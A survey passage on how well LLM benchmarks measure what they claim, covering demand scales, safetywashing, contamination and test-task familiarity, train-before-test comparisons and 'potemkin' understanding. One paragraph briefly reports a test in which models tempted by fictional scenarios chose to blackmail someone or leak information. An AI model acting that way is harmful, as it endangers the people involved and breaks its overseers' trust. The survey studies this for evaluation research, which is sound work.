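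Eighteen scales measure the demands of a question, each with a written guide and examples for every level from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds. Five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the agreed levels.

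The ratings show whether a benchmark matches its label. A good test of logical reasoning should have questions at many levels of logical demand, to separate weak models from strong ones. It should also demand little else, or a model may fail for other reasons. Zhou and colleagues call these properties sensitivity and specificity, and many benchmarks lacked one or the other. A set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other abilities. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time, TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, had too narrow a range of difficulty.

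The same scales also apply to models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher than that level. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences. If a model has an ability of 2 in logical reasoning and a question demands level 4, the model will probably fail, and an evaluator can explain why. A percentage score doesn't let the evaluator predict or explain that failure. It also changes whenever someone adds harder questions, while the ability estimate should stay about the same.

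To test how well the ratings predict a model's success, Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models on all the questions and trained a separate predictor for each model. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5. They compared the ratings with two methods that use the question's text, one based on word embeddings and one on a fine-tuned language model.

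| Questions used for the test | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to those used to train the predictor | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From tasks the predictor had not seen | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

On whole benchmarks that were held out, the ratings still reached 0.75, while the other two methods fell much further. This is good evidence that the scales capture something that carries over from one test to another. A benchmark average can't predict which questions a model will get right, because it gives every question the same chance of success.

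Some of that success comes from features that have little to do with the named capabilities, such as a question's length or how easy its answer is to guess. The ratings also describe what people and GPT-4o think a question demands, but a model may be able to answer without meeting that demand. All the questions were text, and few involved understanding other minds or interacting with anyone. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model tested, answered many of the hardest questions correctly, so testing current models would require harder ones.

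### Finding questions that match a use

A buyer often wants to know something narrower than whether a model can reason, such as whether it can write programs in Go. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches for benchmark questions relevant to a particular use. The user describes the use, and a language model drafts three sample questions to test it. The tool looks for similar questions among about 70,000 from more than 20 collections of benchmarks, and the same language model then removes those that are clearly irrelevant. The search takes about five seconds.

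Ten people who work with language models checked the questions the tool found for 71 uses, making 4,260 judgments. They scored a relevant question as 1, a partly relevant one as 0.5 and an irrelevant one as 0. The average was 0.96 for broad subjects such as law, but 0.58 for uses that already had a specialised benchmark. For those specialised uses, the language model acting as judge gave an average of 0.88. The tool is therefore a good way to find questions, but users still have to read them to check that they are relevant.

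Diddee and colleagues used the tool to look for gaps in coverage. When they searched for questions about writing a function in Python, the language model judged 86.7 per cent of the results relevant, compared with 10 per cent for Go. In creative writing, the figures were 75.9 per cent for fantasy and 51.7 per cent for historical fiction. These percentages describe the search results and depend on the language model's judgment, so they are only a rough guide to how many suitable questions exist. But the large difference between Python and Go suggests that a general programming score may reveal little about a model's ability in Go.

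Diddee and colleagues also compared how eight models ranked on a specialised benchmark and on the questions the tool had retrieved for the same use. The rankings agreed well for some uses and reversed for others. On Hinduism, the best models on a multiple-choice test of religious knowledge were among the worst on retrieved questions that required them to complete a passage. The researchers attribute such reversals to differences in scoring, in how each benchmark defines the skill, and in whether a question requires recall or application.

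Some of the reversals may instead come from poor matches between capabilities and prompts. For "solving puzzles", one retrieved prompt was a request for help from someone who had never done a crossword, which is more a test of giving advice. Eight models are also very few for comparing rankings. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

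### Separating one capability from another

A benchmark can contain suitable questions and still measure something other than its label. Researchers can check for this with discriminant evidence, and safety benchmarks have been an important case. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with general capabilities across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with both capability and the compute used in training. A developer could therefore build a more capable model and present its higher safety score as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

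Later work suggests that some safety scores do mostly follow capability, but that this depends on the benchmark and how people score it. Wang and colleagues compared 20 models' results on R-Judge and MMLU, a set of exam questions. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, but in the same answers, the share of safe records that models correctly identified as safe had a correlation of only 0.16. In another test, with fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information, models with more knowledge tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44).

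Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, testing 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They excluded eight benchmarks because of formatting problems or scores that barely separated the models. They grouped the rest under labels such as reasoning, knowledge and bias, and checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked models more similarly than benchmarks with different labels.

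Among the safety benchmarks, those for bias often disagreed with one another, as did those for refusal, which test whether models decline harmful requests. Disagreement doesn't prove that the tests are poor, since bias may be several different things. But poor reasoning can also lower a model's score on BBQ, a widely used bias test. One BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage gives no way to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with a difference in average correlation of 0.15 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias measure that companies report when they release a model, so better reasoning could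 easily be mistaken for less bias.

Capability labels had the opposite problem. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other, but they agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks. Desai and colleagues checked this by predicting individual answers in two ways, either giving each model a single ability for a pair of benchmarks or giving it a separate ability for each. If the benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict the answers noticeably better.

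Using separate abilities for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark raised the AUROC by an average of 0.011, less than the 0.016 gain for two reasoning benchmarks. The gain was 0.062 for benchmarks of refusal paired with benchmarks of over-refusal, which test whether models decline harmless requests, so the method can detect a difference where one exists. Researchers had designed the over-refusal tests specifically to catch what the refusal tests missed.

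Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as a shared label. Tests in which a language model judges free-form answers were especially likely to rank models alike. Campbell and Fiske's social intelligence test had the same weakness, since its parts agreed better with similar tasks in a different test than with each other.

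Reasoning and knowledge may still be separate capabilities despite these results. Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor that affects scores on most benchmarks, and doing so might reveal a difference. They also used only single-turn questions, and they chose many of the labels themselves because benchmark designers had described their aims vaguely. Developers who train for one kind of test often train for the others, which could make separate abilities look like one. But anyone who reports reasoning and knowledge as separate categories needs some evidence that they are separate, which these benchmark rankings don't provide.

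## Checking how much a score owes to preparation for the test

Even when a benchmark measures the ability its label names, a model's score can overstate that ability because of what the model was trained on. The model may have been trained on the test questions, which is called contamination, or on similar tasks, which gives it task familiarity. A check for one usually doesn't detect the other.

### Searching the training data

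The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. Developers usually look for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or word fragments) that appear in both. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists the decisions this requires, such as how long a run has to be, whether near matches count, and how many matches make a question suspect. Two developers who make different decisions could report different amounts of overlap for the same data.

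The search also produces false matches and misses real leaks. For example, the phrase "where B is the area of the base and h is the height" appears in both the MATH benchmark and The Pile, a public collection of training text. Many geometry textbooks contain something similar, so the match is weak evidence of a leak. A search for exact wording also misses translations, summaries and paraphrases. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites experiments in which the search missed paraphrased questions that still raised scores.

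Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data for test material. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues checked what the developers of 30 well-known models had disclosed by September 2024, and found enough information about the overlap between training and test data for only nine. Four had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published an analysis of the overlap or described how they filtered it out.

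### Getting a model to recite the test

Testers who can't see the training data have to look for signs in the model's behaviour that it has seen the test. One method is to give the model the first part of a question and check whether it can write the rest. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) uses the first 80 per cent, because reasoning models given less tend to start answering the question instead of completing it. But a model can sometimes guess the last fifth of a question it has never seen.

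Another method uses the order of the questions. The order in a published file is usually arbitrary, so a model should assign it no higher probability than a shuffled order unless it was trained on the file. This is a sound statistical test, but it misses questions that reached the training data one at a time or in different words.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) uses a more conclusive method. The researchers tested four base models, which are pretrained but not fine-tuned. They gave each model a few solved examples and a benchmark question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model tends to continue a pattern, so it goes on to write more questions and answers. Some of the models wrote out other questions from the same test word for word, with the correct answers.

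Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced test questions most often. After solving one problem from HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, it produced the next four in order, including the original author's misspelling of "example" as "examble". The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model's output matched the full question, any options and the reference answer. By that rule, ERNIE leaked 96.3 per cent of HumanEval, 85.4 per cent of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80.1 per cent of GSM8K. For DeepSeek's model, the figures were 9.1, 0 and 0.8 per cent.

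The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The recitations are hard to explain without contamination, because a model would not guess a whole test question along with its typing error. But the adjusted scores don't show what the models can do, because they count every leaked question as wrong, including any that the model could have solved without having seen it. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2 to 17.2. Only 19.9 per cent of the questions had not leaked, and ERNIE answered about 86 per cent of those correctly, compared with about 92 per cent of the leaked ones.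 Either it is good at school mathematics anyway, or it had also memorised many questions that it didn't recite. Its first place among the four models is not credible, but the evidence doesn't establish that it belongs in last place.

A model may be contaminated even if it reproduces none of the benchmark's text. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems with more thorough tests, but by the same rule, only 6.1 per cent of it appeared in ERNIE's output, presumably because the reference solutions are written differently. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues add that a developer could fine-tune a model not to reveal its training data.

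Tests of agents also show signs of leaks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* includes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which OpenAI and Google both report under coding. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and hidden tests check that each of the four voices stays within a certain range. The instructions don't mention the ranges, but when the researchers asked the model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the instructions, it included all four ranges.

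Vocal ranges are standard textbook material, so this could have been a good guess. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated an apparent hidden rule while working on nine of 63 tasks, whereas its predecessor did so on one. A language model judged this, and a more capable agent may be better at anticipating what a grader will check. That explanation is harder to apply to an earlier report by Schaeffer and Räuker, in which the newer model kept applying a hidden rule after they edited the task to contradict it.

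### Fresh questions and altered questions

Evaluators can avoid searching for leaks by using questions written after the model was trained. OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. According to Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, others later found that the model solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems they tried but none of the more recent ones. The next model may train on the new questions, though, so evaluators need to replace them regularly, which is expensive and makes it harder to compare scores over time.

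GSM1k is a set of new problems written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) reports that some model families lost up to 8 per cent in accuracy on the new problems, while others lost almost nothing.

It takes less work to alter existing questions. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, for example by requiring lowercase file names. In the replication in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 per cent on the original tasks to 68.0 on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5. The paper suggests that the models may have overfitted to the original tasks. The altered tasks may also be harder. Testing a model known not to have been trained on the original tasks would help to separate the two explanations.

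### What a drop proves

Opoku and Banahene set out the problem for questions that have been reworded but keep the same numbers and answer. Let Δ be a model's accuracy on the original wording minus its accuracy on the new wording. Then

Δ = τ + b,

where τ is the advantage from having seen the original and b is the gap that rewording would cause in a model that had never seen either version. An evaluator can measure Δ but not b, which may be large. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, other researchers found that uncontaminated models did about 21 points worse on paraphrases.

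To estimate b, Opoku and Banahene use a set of private questions that no model can have seen, and reword them in the same way. If rewording lowers a model's score by six points on a public benchmark and by four on the private questions, the best estimate of τ is two points. Because rewording may affect the two sets differently, they also report how the estimate changes as the assumed difference grows.

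A drop on reworded questions is therefore evidence of contamination only if it is larger than rewording alone would cause. The absence of a drop is even weaker evidence against contamination. Opoku and Banahene added the wording of 100 questions to the fine-tuning data of four models. Accuracy on those questions rose by 25 points compared with questions they had not added, but it also rose by 19 points on paraphrases that the models had never seen. An evaluator comparing the two versions would find a gap of only about six points and miss about 76 per cent of the effect (95 per cent interval from 50 to 113).

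They also audited five open models on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and found no sign that the models did better on the original wording. They don't conclude that the models are uncontaminated, because their rule for claiming contamination is so cautious that it would detect a real ten-point advantage in only 5 to 11 per cent of audits. Changing the numbers in a question so that the memorised answer is wrong should catch more contamination, but the new question is also more likely to differ in difficulty.

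A drop in score on entirely new questions is also ambiguous, because it may come from memorised answers or from practice on the original benchmark's particular mix of problem types and phrasing. A model that does equally well on new questions may still owe much of its score to practice, because practice that helps with GSM8K also helps with new problems in the same style.

### Giving older and newer models the same practice

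Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured models' familiarity with a test task without knowing what any model had trained on. They couldn't undo the relevant training some models had already had, so they used a method called train-before-test, in which they trained all the models on the same additional task data and compared them again.

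"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" divides 56 open base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Around then, developers' technical reports began to mention practices that could amount to training on the test task. Some developers added instructions and answers to their pretraining data, or rewrote ordinary text as questions and answers. Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking how different mixtures affected benchmark scores.

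A newer model may do better simply because it used more compute, so the comparison had to allow for that. The researchers estimated pretraining compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. Llama 2 7B, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, comes to about 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs. They then fitted this formula to the scores on each benchmark:

A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

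Here A is accuracy, C is compute, and r is the accuracy of random guessing (0.25 on a test with four options). Below the threshold c_e, models do no better than guessing, and above it accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute at a rate α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and ε is noise. The important number is θ, the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute. If θ is 0.073 and an older model scores 50 per cent, a newer one with the same compute should score 57.3 per cent.

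On MMLU, θ was 0.073. On GSM8K it was 0.191, or 19 percentage points. Both were statistically significant.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and some rose from chance-level scores to well above chance. When the researchers refitted the formula, θ was only about 0.005 in size on both benchmarks and no longer statistically significant.

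The researchers tested their explanation by trying to create the same gap artificially. Using only older models, they trained a copy of each on the practice material and compared the copies with the originals. The copies had an advantage of 0.086 on MMLU and 0.223 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. Training both groups on the practice material reduced the gap to about 0.006.

Another experiment helps to separate familiarity from contamination. Evaluators usually score ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question (cloze evaluation). On MMLU, the model sees all four options and chooses a letter. With cloze evaluation, newer models had no significant advantage on ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag. When the same questions were in MMLU's format, newer models led by 0.120 on ARC-Challenge and 0.114 on HellaSwag.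 Their lead on MMLU almost disappeared with cloze evaluation. If newer models had memorised the answers, they should have had an advantage in both formats. Most of their lead on MMLU seems to come from being better at multiple-choice questions rather than from knowing more.

The effect was large enough to change which models looked best. Before the extra practice, Qwen 1.5 appeared far superior to Llama 2 and Pythia, and the Pythia models did no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families improved with compute in much the same way. Equal practice also shrank the improvement since November 2023 in the best accuracy at each level of compute. Measured as the area between the old and new curves, that improvement fell from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K.

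### How far the explanation goes

The result doesn't depend much on the November cutoff. When the researchers moved it to September 2023 or January 2024, the gaps changed somewhat in size but again almost vanished once the models had equal training for the test. A classifier given each model's compute and GSM8K accuracy distinguished older models from newer ones with 73.9 per cent accuracy. After the older models received this training, its accuracy fell to 52.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

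The causal claim is less secure. It depends on the assumptions that practice eventually stops helping, that every model received enough practice to reach that point, and that fine-tuning a finished model has about the same effect as including similar material in pretraining. Even if these assumptions hold, the estimate of any remaining advantage for newer models on GSM8K has a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data don't rule out a real improvement of several points.

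The two benchmarks also support different conclusions. The practice material for MMLU contained little of the knowledge it tests, which suggests that the older models mainly learned how to answer questions in MMLU's format. For GSM8K, the older models practised on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems and may well have become better at mathematics. Giving the models equal practice shows that more training of this kind could close the newer models' lead, but not whether the training improved a skill or just prepared the models for the test.

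The researchers compare training on the test task to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which helped some runners and later became common for all athletes. They don't regard it as cheating. The comparison at equal compute also leaves out one improvement in the newer models. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B after a similar amount of pretraining compute, and it is much cheaper to run because it has about a ninth as many parameters.

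### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models show no sign of it and larger ones improve sharply beyond a certain size. This worries people who try to forecast AI progress, because they couldn't predict such an ability by testing small models. Performance on MMLU seemed to follow this pattern. Older models' accuracy stayed near 25 per cent until pretraining compute reached about 10²² FLOPs, then began to climb.

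Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested these models repeatedly while training them on the practice questions. Before this training, MMLU accuracy began to rise at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. After 64,000 questions, it began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about 23 times less compute. The sudden jump in accuracy had also largely become a steady rise. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63 per cent of the variation before the training and 95 per cent after it. GSM8K showed a similar pattern.

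Some researchers had argued that emergence, a sudden jump in scores as models get larger, is an illusion created by scoring each answer as right or wrong. They expected a measure that gives partial credit for confidence in the correct answer to show smooth progress. On MMLU, the jump remained with such a measure, but it became smoother with cloze evaluation, which doesn't use lettered options. Small models often tend strongly to choose option A, whatever the question. So the small models probably knew some of the answers, and what appeared suddenly in larger models was mostly the ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

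This explains the jumps on two benchmarks. Other sudden improvements may have different causes, but anyone who claims an ability is emergent should first check whether smaller models show it after some practice with the test format.

### Whether tests agree better after equal practice

The train-before-test study by Zhang and colleagues also examined how equal practice affects rankings. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's own training questions. They kept the best of several training settings for each model and benchmark pair, which left 1,464 fine-tuned models.

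Agreement between benchmarks rose in 274 of the 276 pairs, and the average Kendall's tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, that means two benchmarks rank a pair of models in the same order about 88 per cent of the time, up from 76 per cent. The largest changes were in benchmarks that had seemed to measure something unusual. For NQ-Open, which has factual questions without answer options, average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

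Agreement between the benchmarks rose with equal practice. Like the stronger first component, this suggests that developers prepared for each benchmark separately. If the benchmarks had agreed only because some developers prepared for all of them, equal practice should have reduced the agreement.

The fine-tuning itself might have created the agreement, for instance by making the models more alike. Zhang and colleagues checked this using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, on text from 2025 that none of the models could have seen. Among base models, the perplexity ranking before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterward, with an average tau of 0.78, so the fine-tuning is unlikely to have produced the agreement. Among models already tuned to follow instructions, tau was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues expected this, because instruction tuning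 tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

Greater agreement between benchmarks helps someone choosing a model to train further, but it doesn't help justify the categories. After equal practice, the question-answering benchmarks had an average tau of 0.83 with each other and 0.81 with common-sense benchmarks. The two benchmarks of physics, biology and chemistry agreed with each other less (0.77) than with the question-answering ones (0.81). Mathematics is the clearest exception, with a tau of 0.84 within the category and between 0.66 and 0.77 with the others, but the 0.84 comes from the category's only two benchmarks.

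### Practice without an answer key

Many benchmarks have no training questions, and the choice of substitute training data can change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets in turn. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 per cent depending on the dataset.

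Their alternative, published in March 2026, uses reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself and needs only one question with a known answer. It has two stages:

1. The model makes 32 attempts at the question with the known answer, and a program rewards the correct ones. Repeating this teaches the model what kind of answer the test expects.
2. The model moves on to the benchmark's other questions, without their answers. It makes 32 attempts at each, and the program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it.

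Suppose 20 of the 32 attempts at a problem give the answer 12. Training then makes the model more likely to answer 12, whether or not that is right. The second stage can't supply a fact that the model never produces. It mainly makes the model give its most common answer more consistently, so it helps only if that answer is usually correct.

Both stages are necessary, at least for unfamiliar tasks. Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage when training a small model on MIMIC-CDM, a test of diagnosis from patients' records. The model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93 per cent of the time. Giving the same answer every time guarantees a majority, so the model received a full reward with an accuracy of 25 per cent.

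Researchers used the two-stage method to examine claims that fine-tuning had made models better at reasoning. In published results, variants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning scored an average of 27.07 percentage points higher than the base model. After the base model and the variants all went through the procedure, the gap nearly disappeared, and the base model outscored several variants. The gaps were also small on four mathematics benchmarks and for a version with 1.5 billion parameters.

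DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception. Its developers had trained it on reasoning written by a much stronger model, and it remained consistently ahead. This is evidence that the procedure doesn't erase every difference between models. It also suggests that learning from a stronger model can produce gains beyond those from a little practice on the test.

Because the models had practised on the test questions, Wang and Heckel checked whether the models had merely adapted to those questions. They split MATH500 into halves, trained on one and tested on both. Models scored almost as well on the half they had not seen. The gains therefore carry over to new questions of the same kind, though the check doesn't show whether they extend to other kinds of mathematics.

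The procedure was also more stable than supervised fine-tuning. Its results varied by less than 1 per cent when Wang and Heckel changed the example in the first stage. The comparison isn't quite fair, because replacing one example is a much smaller change than replacing a whole dataset.

They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in task familiarity. This seems especially likely for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, whose score on MATH500 rose from a published 0.6 per cent to 40.5 per cent after the procedure. One worked example and some voting are unlikely to have taught it that much mathematics, so it probably had most of the ability already.

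The 27-point gap, however, comes from scores in other papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later scores themselves, so different prompts and settings may explain part of the change. Several of the variants had also been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and the procedure gave the base model a shorter round of much the same training. Whether that training revealed an ability or created it depends partly on how those terms are defined.

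### Potential and out-of-the-box performance

These methods require access to a model's weights (its parameters), or at least a service that lets outsiders fine-tune it. Some commercial developers don't make that easy, so outsiders can't readily give equal practice to the models in OpenAI's or Google's launch tables, which are the ones most readers want to know about.

All the results come from open models, nearly all of them small. Wang and Heckel's main results come from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. The largest model in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had 70 billion parameters and dated from 2023. The leading models of 2026 have had much more training on tasks like those in benchmarks, so extra practice might change their scores very little, but nobody has shown this.

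The methods also take a lot of compute or work only for some tasks. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips. The majority-vote method needs less compute. In one comparison, it used 6.6 times as much as an ordinary evaluation, while supervised fine-tuning used 32 times as much. But it isn't suited to writing code, because agreement between programs doesn't reliably show that they are correct.

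Testing models after equal practice also measures their potential, which may differ from what users get. On MIMIC-CDM, the medical model MedGemma-3-4B rose from 69.4 to 86 per cent after this practice. A hospital that used the model as downloaded would get a score closer to the lower figure. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting scores from both before and after practice.

They also ask benchmark designers to publish training questions along with their tests, so that evaluators can give every model the same practice. If developers also trained on those questions, it would do little harm to comparisons made after equal practice, but it would make the ordinary scores in launch tables even harder to interpret.

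## Checking whether a model can use the concepts it can explain

A person who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one and write one. Teachers rely on links like this when they set exams, because they only have time to ask a few questions about a subject. A language model may have learned the explanation without learning to do either of the other two. Giving every model the same practice before the exam would not reveal this gap, since all of them might have it.

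### Why an exam can work for people and fail for models

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. For example, someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs only an example or two to notice. Developers test models on many of the same exams that people take, such as the AIME mathematics competition. If models make mistakes that people never make, questions chosen to catch human mistakes may miss them.

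Let X be the set of all text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1} that assigns 1 to text that is valid under that interpretation and 0 to the rest. There is one correct interpretation, f\*. The set F_h contains every interpretation a person might have, including f\* and all human misunderstandings. A keystone set S is a minimal subset of X such that any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on all of S must be f\* itself.

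Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways. Some think the syllable pattern is five, eight, five, and others think any three-line poem counts. A teacher shows them a poem with the correct pattern and another with three lines of four syllables each, and asks which are haiku. The first group wrongly rejects the correct poem, and the second wrongly accepts the other one. Only someone who understands haiku gets both right, so the two questions form a keystone set.

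Suppose a model accepts any three lines totaling 17 syllables. It answers both questions correctly but would also accept a poem with lines of six, six and five syllables. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a case a potemkin, after the fake villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. A model has potemkin understanding if it matches f\* on a keystone set but not everywhere.

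"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" states that keystone sets are valid for models if F_l, the set of interpretations a model might have, equals F_h, the set a human might have. This condition is stronger than necessary. The test also works if F_l is only part of F_h, because it will still catch a model that makes just some of the human mistakes. It will even catch a new kind of mistake if that mistake leads to a wrong answer on the keystone questions.

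In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", and GPT-4o completed the third with "soft". When asked separately whether those words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

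Mancoridis and colleagues think no person would give this combination of answers. That seems a little strong, since someone thinking about the cat in the poem might write "soft" and notice the problem only when asked. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) suggests that the model has several real but poorly integrated capacities, so its understanding need not be an illusion. It also points out that behaviour alone can't show whether the right mechanism is missing, unused or overridden. Whichever is true, the model's correct explanation was a poor guide to whether it could apply the rule.

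### Defining a concept and then using it

To find out how common such cases are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used a correct definition as the keystone, and the models gave one 94.2 per cent of the time. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- In classification, they decided whether an example fitted the concept.
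- In generation, they wrote an example under constraints, such as one about friendship that used dialogue and the word "gravity".
- In editing, they changed an example so that it did or didn't fit, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers on concepts that the model had defined correctly. For classification, the researchers doubled this share so that a model guessing between the two options would have a rate of 1. The overall classification rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5 per cent of answers were wrong. The researchers didn't double the other two rates, so 0.40 means that 40 per cent of answers were wrong.

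A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger. But the post then halves all three rates, which makes the generation and editing results look twice as good as they were. The conference version of the paper gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, although the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.

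| Task | Published potemkin rate | Wrong answers, overall | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | 27.5% | 27% | 21% | 35% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% | 40% | 71% | 16% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 34% | 42% | 29% |

The figures for each subject are simple averages of the seven models' rates, with the doubling removed. They differ widely between subjects, which the overall rates don't show.

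Generation was hardest in game theory, where two of the models failed every time. One prompt required a three-by-three table of payoffs with a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing), sometimes with no number repeated. Many people who understand Pareto optimality would need several attempts to make such a table, so some of these failures may come from the difficulty of meeting all the constraints at once and not from misunderstanding the concept.

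Classification was hardest for psychological biases, where the labels are also the most open to dispute. The examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a particular bias, and the majority view became the correct answer. A model could give the same answer as one of the psychologists and still be marked wrong. But models also misclassified about a quarter of the literary examples and a fifth of the game theory ones, so the effect remains when the biases are left out.

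### How much a correct definition proves

The LessWrong post objects that students often memorise definitions to pass exams without understanding much. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people, because F_h includes interpretations that let someone define a concept perfectly and still answer other questions about it wrongly. The 94.2 per cent figure would then be much weaker evidence than the argument requires.

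Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this, and simulated larger keystone sets that also required up to four correct classifications. They counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more classification questions correctly. The average rose from 0.19 with the definition alone as the keystone to 0.40 with four added classifications, which is still low. But the standard is demanding, since a model with a 95 per cent chance of getting each question right would get ten in a row right only about 60 per cent of the time.

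Newer evidence also suggests that a model's ability to define a concept is weak evidence that it understands the concept. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models notice when someone has spoiled a definition. Every model missed the problem in 69 of the spoiled definitions, and 62 of these had structural faults, such as a missing condition. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a spoiled definition that at least one of the other models correctly rejected. One of these definitions described a standby component that takes over when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure has to be in the primary component. A model might recite the full definition and still accept the incomplete one. Some of the incomplete definitions are probably good enough for everyday use, so accepting them isn't always a serious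 mistake.

The lack of a human comparison group is a bigger problem. Mancoridis and colleagues claim that models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't, but a high error rate can't show that unless we know how people do on the same tasks. They give examples of mistakes they think no competent person would make. In one, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, then gave an impossible length for the third side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. The example is persuasive, but they chose it to make the point. To support the claim, they would have needed to give the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly.

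### Checking a model against itself

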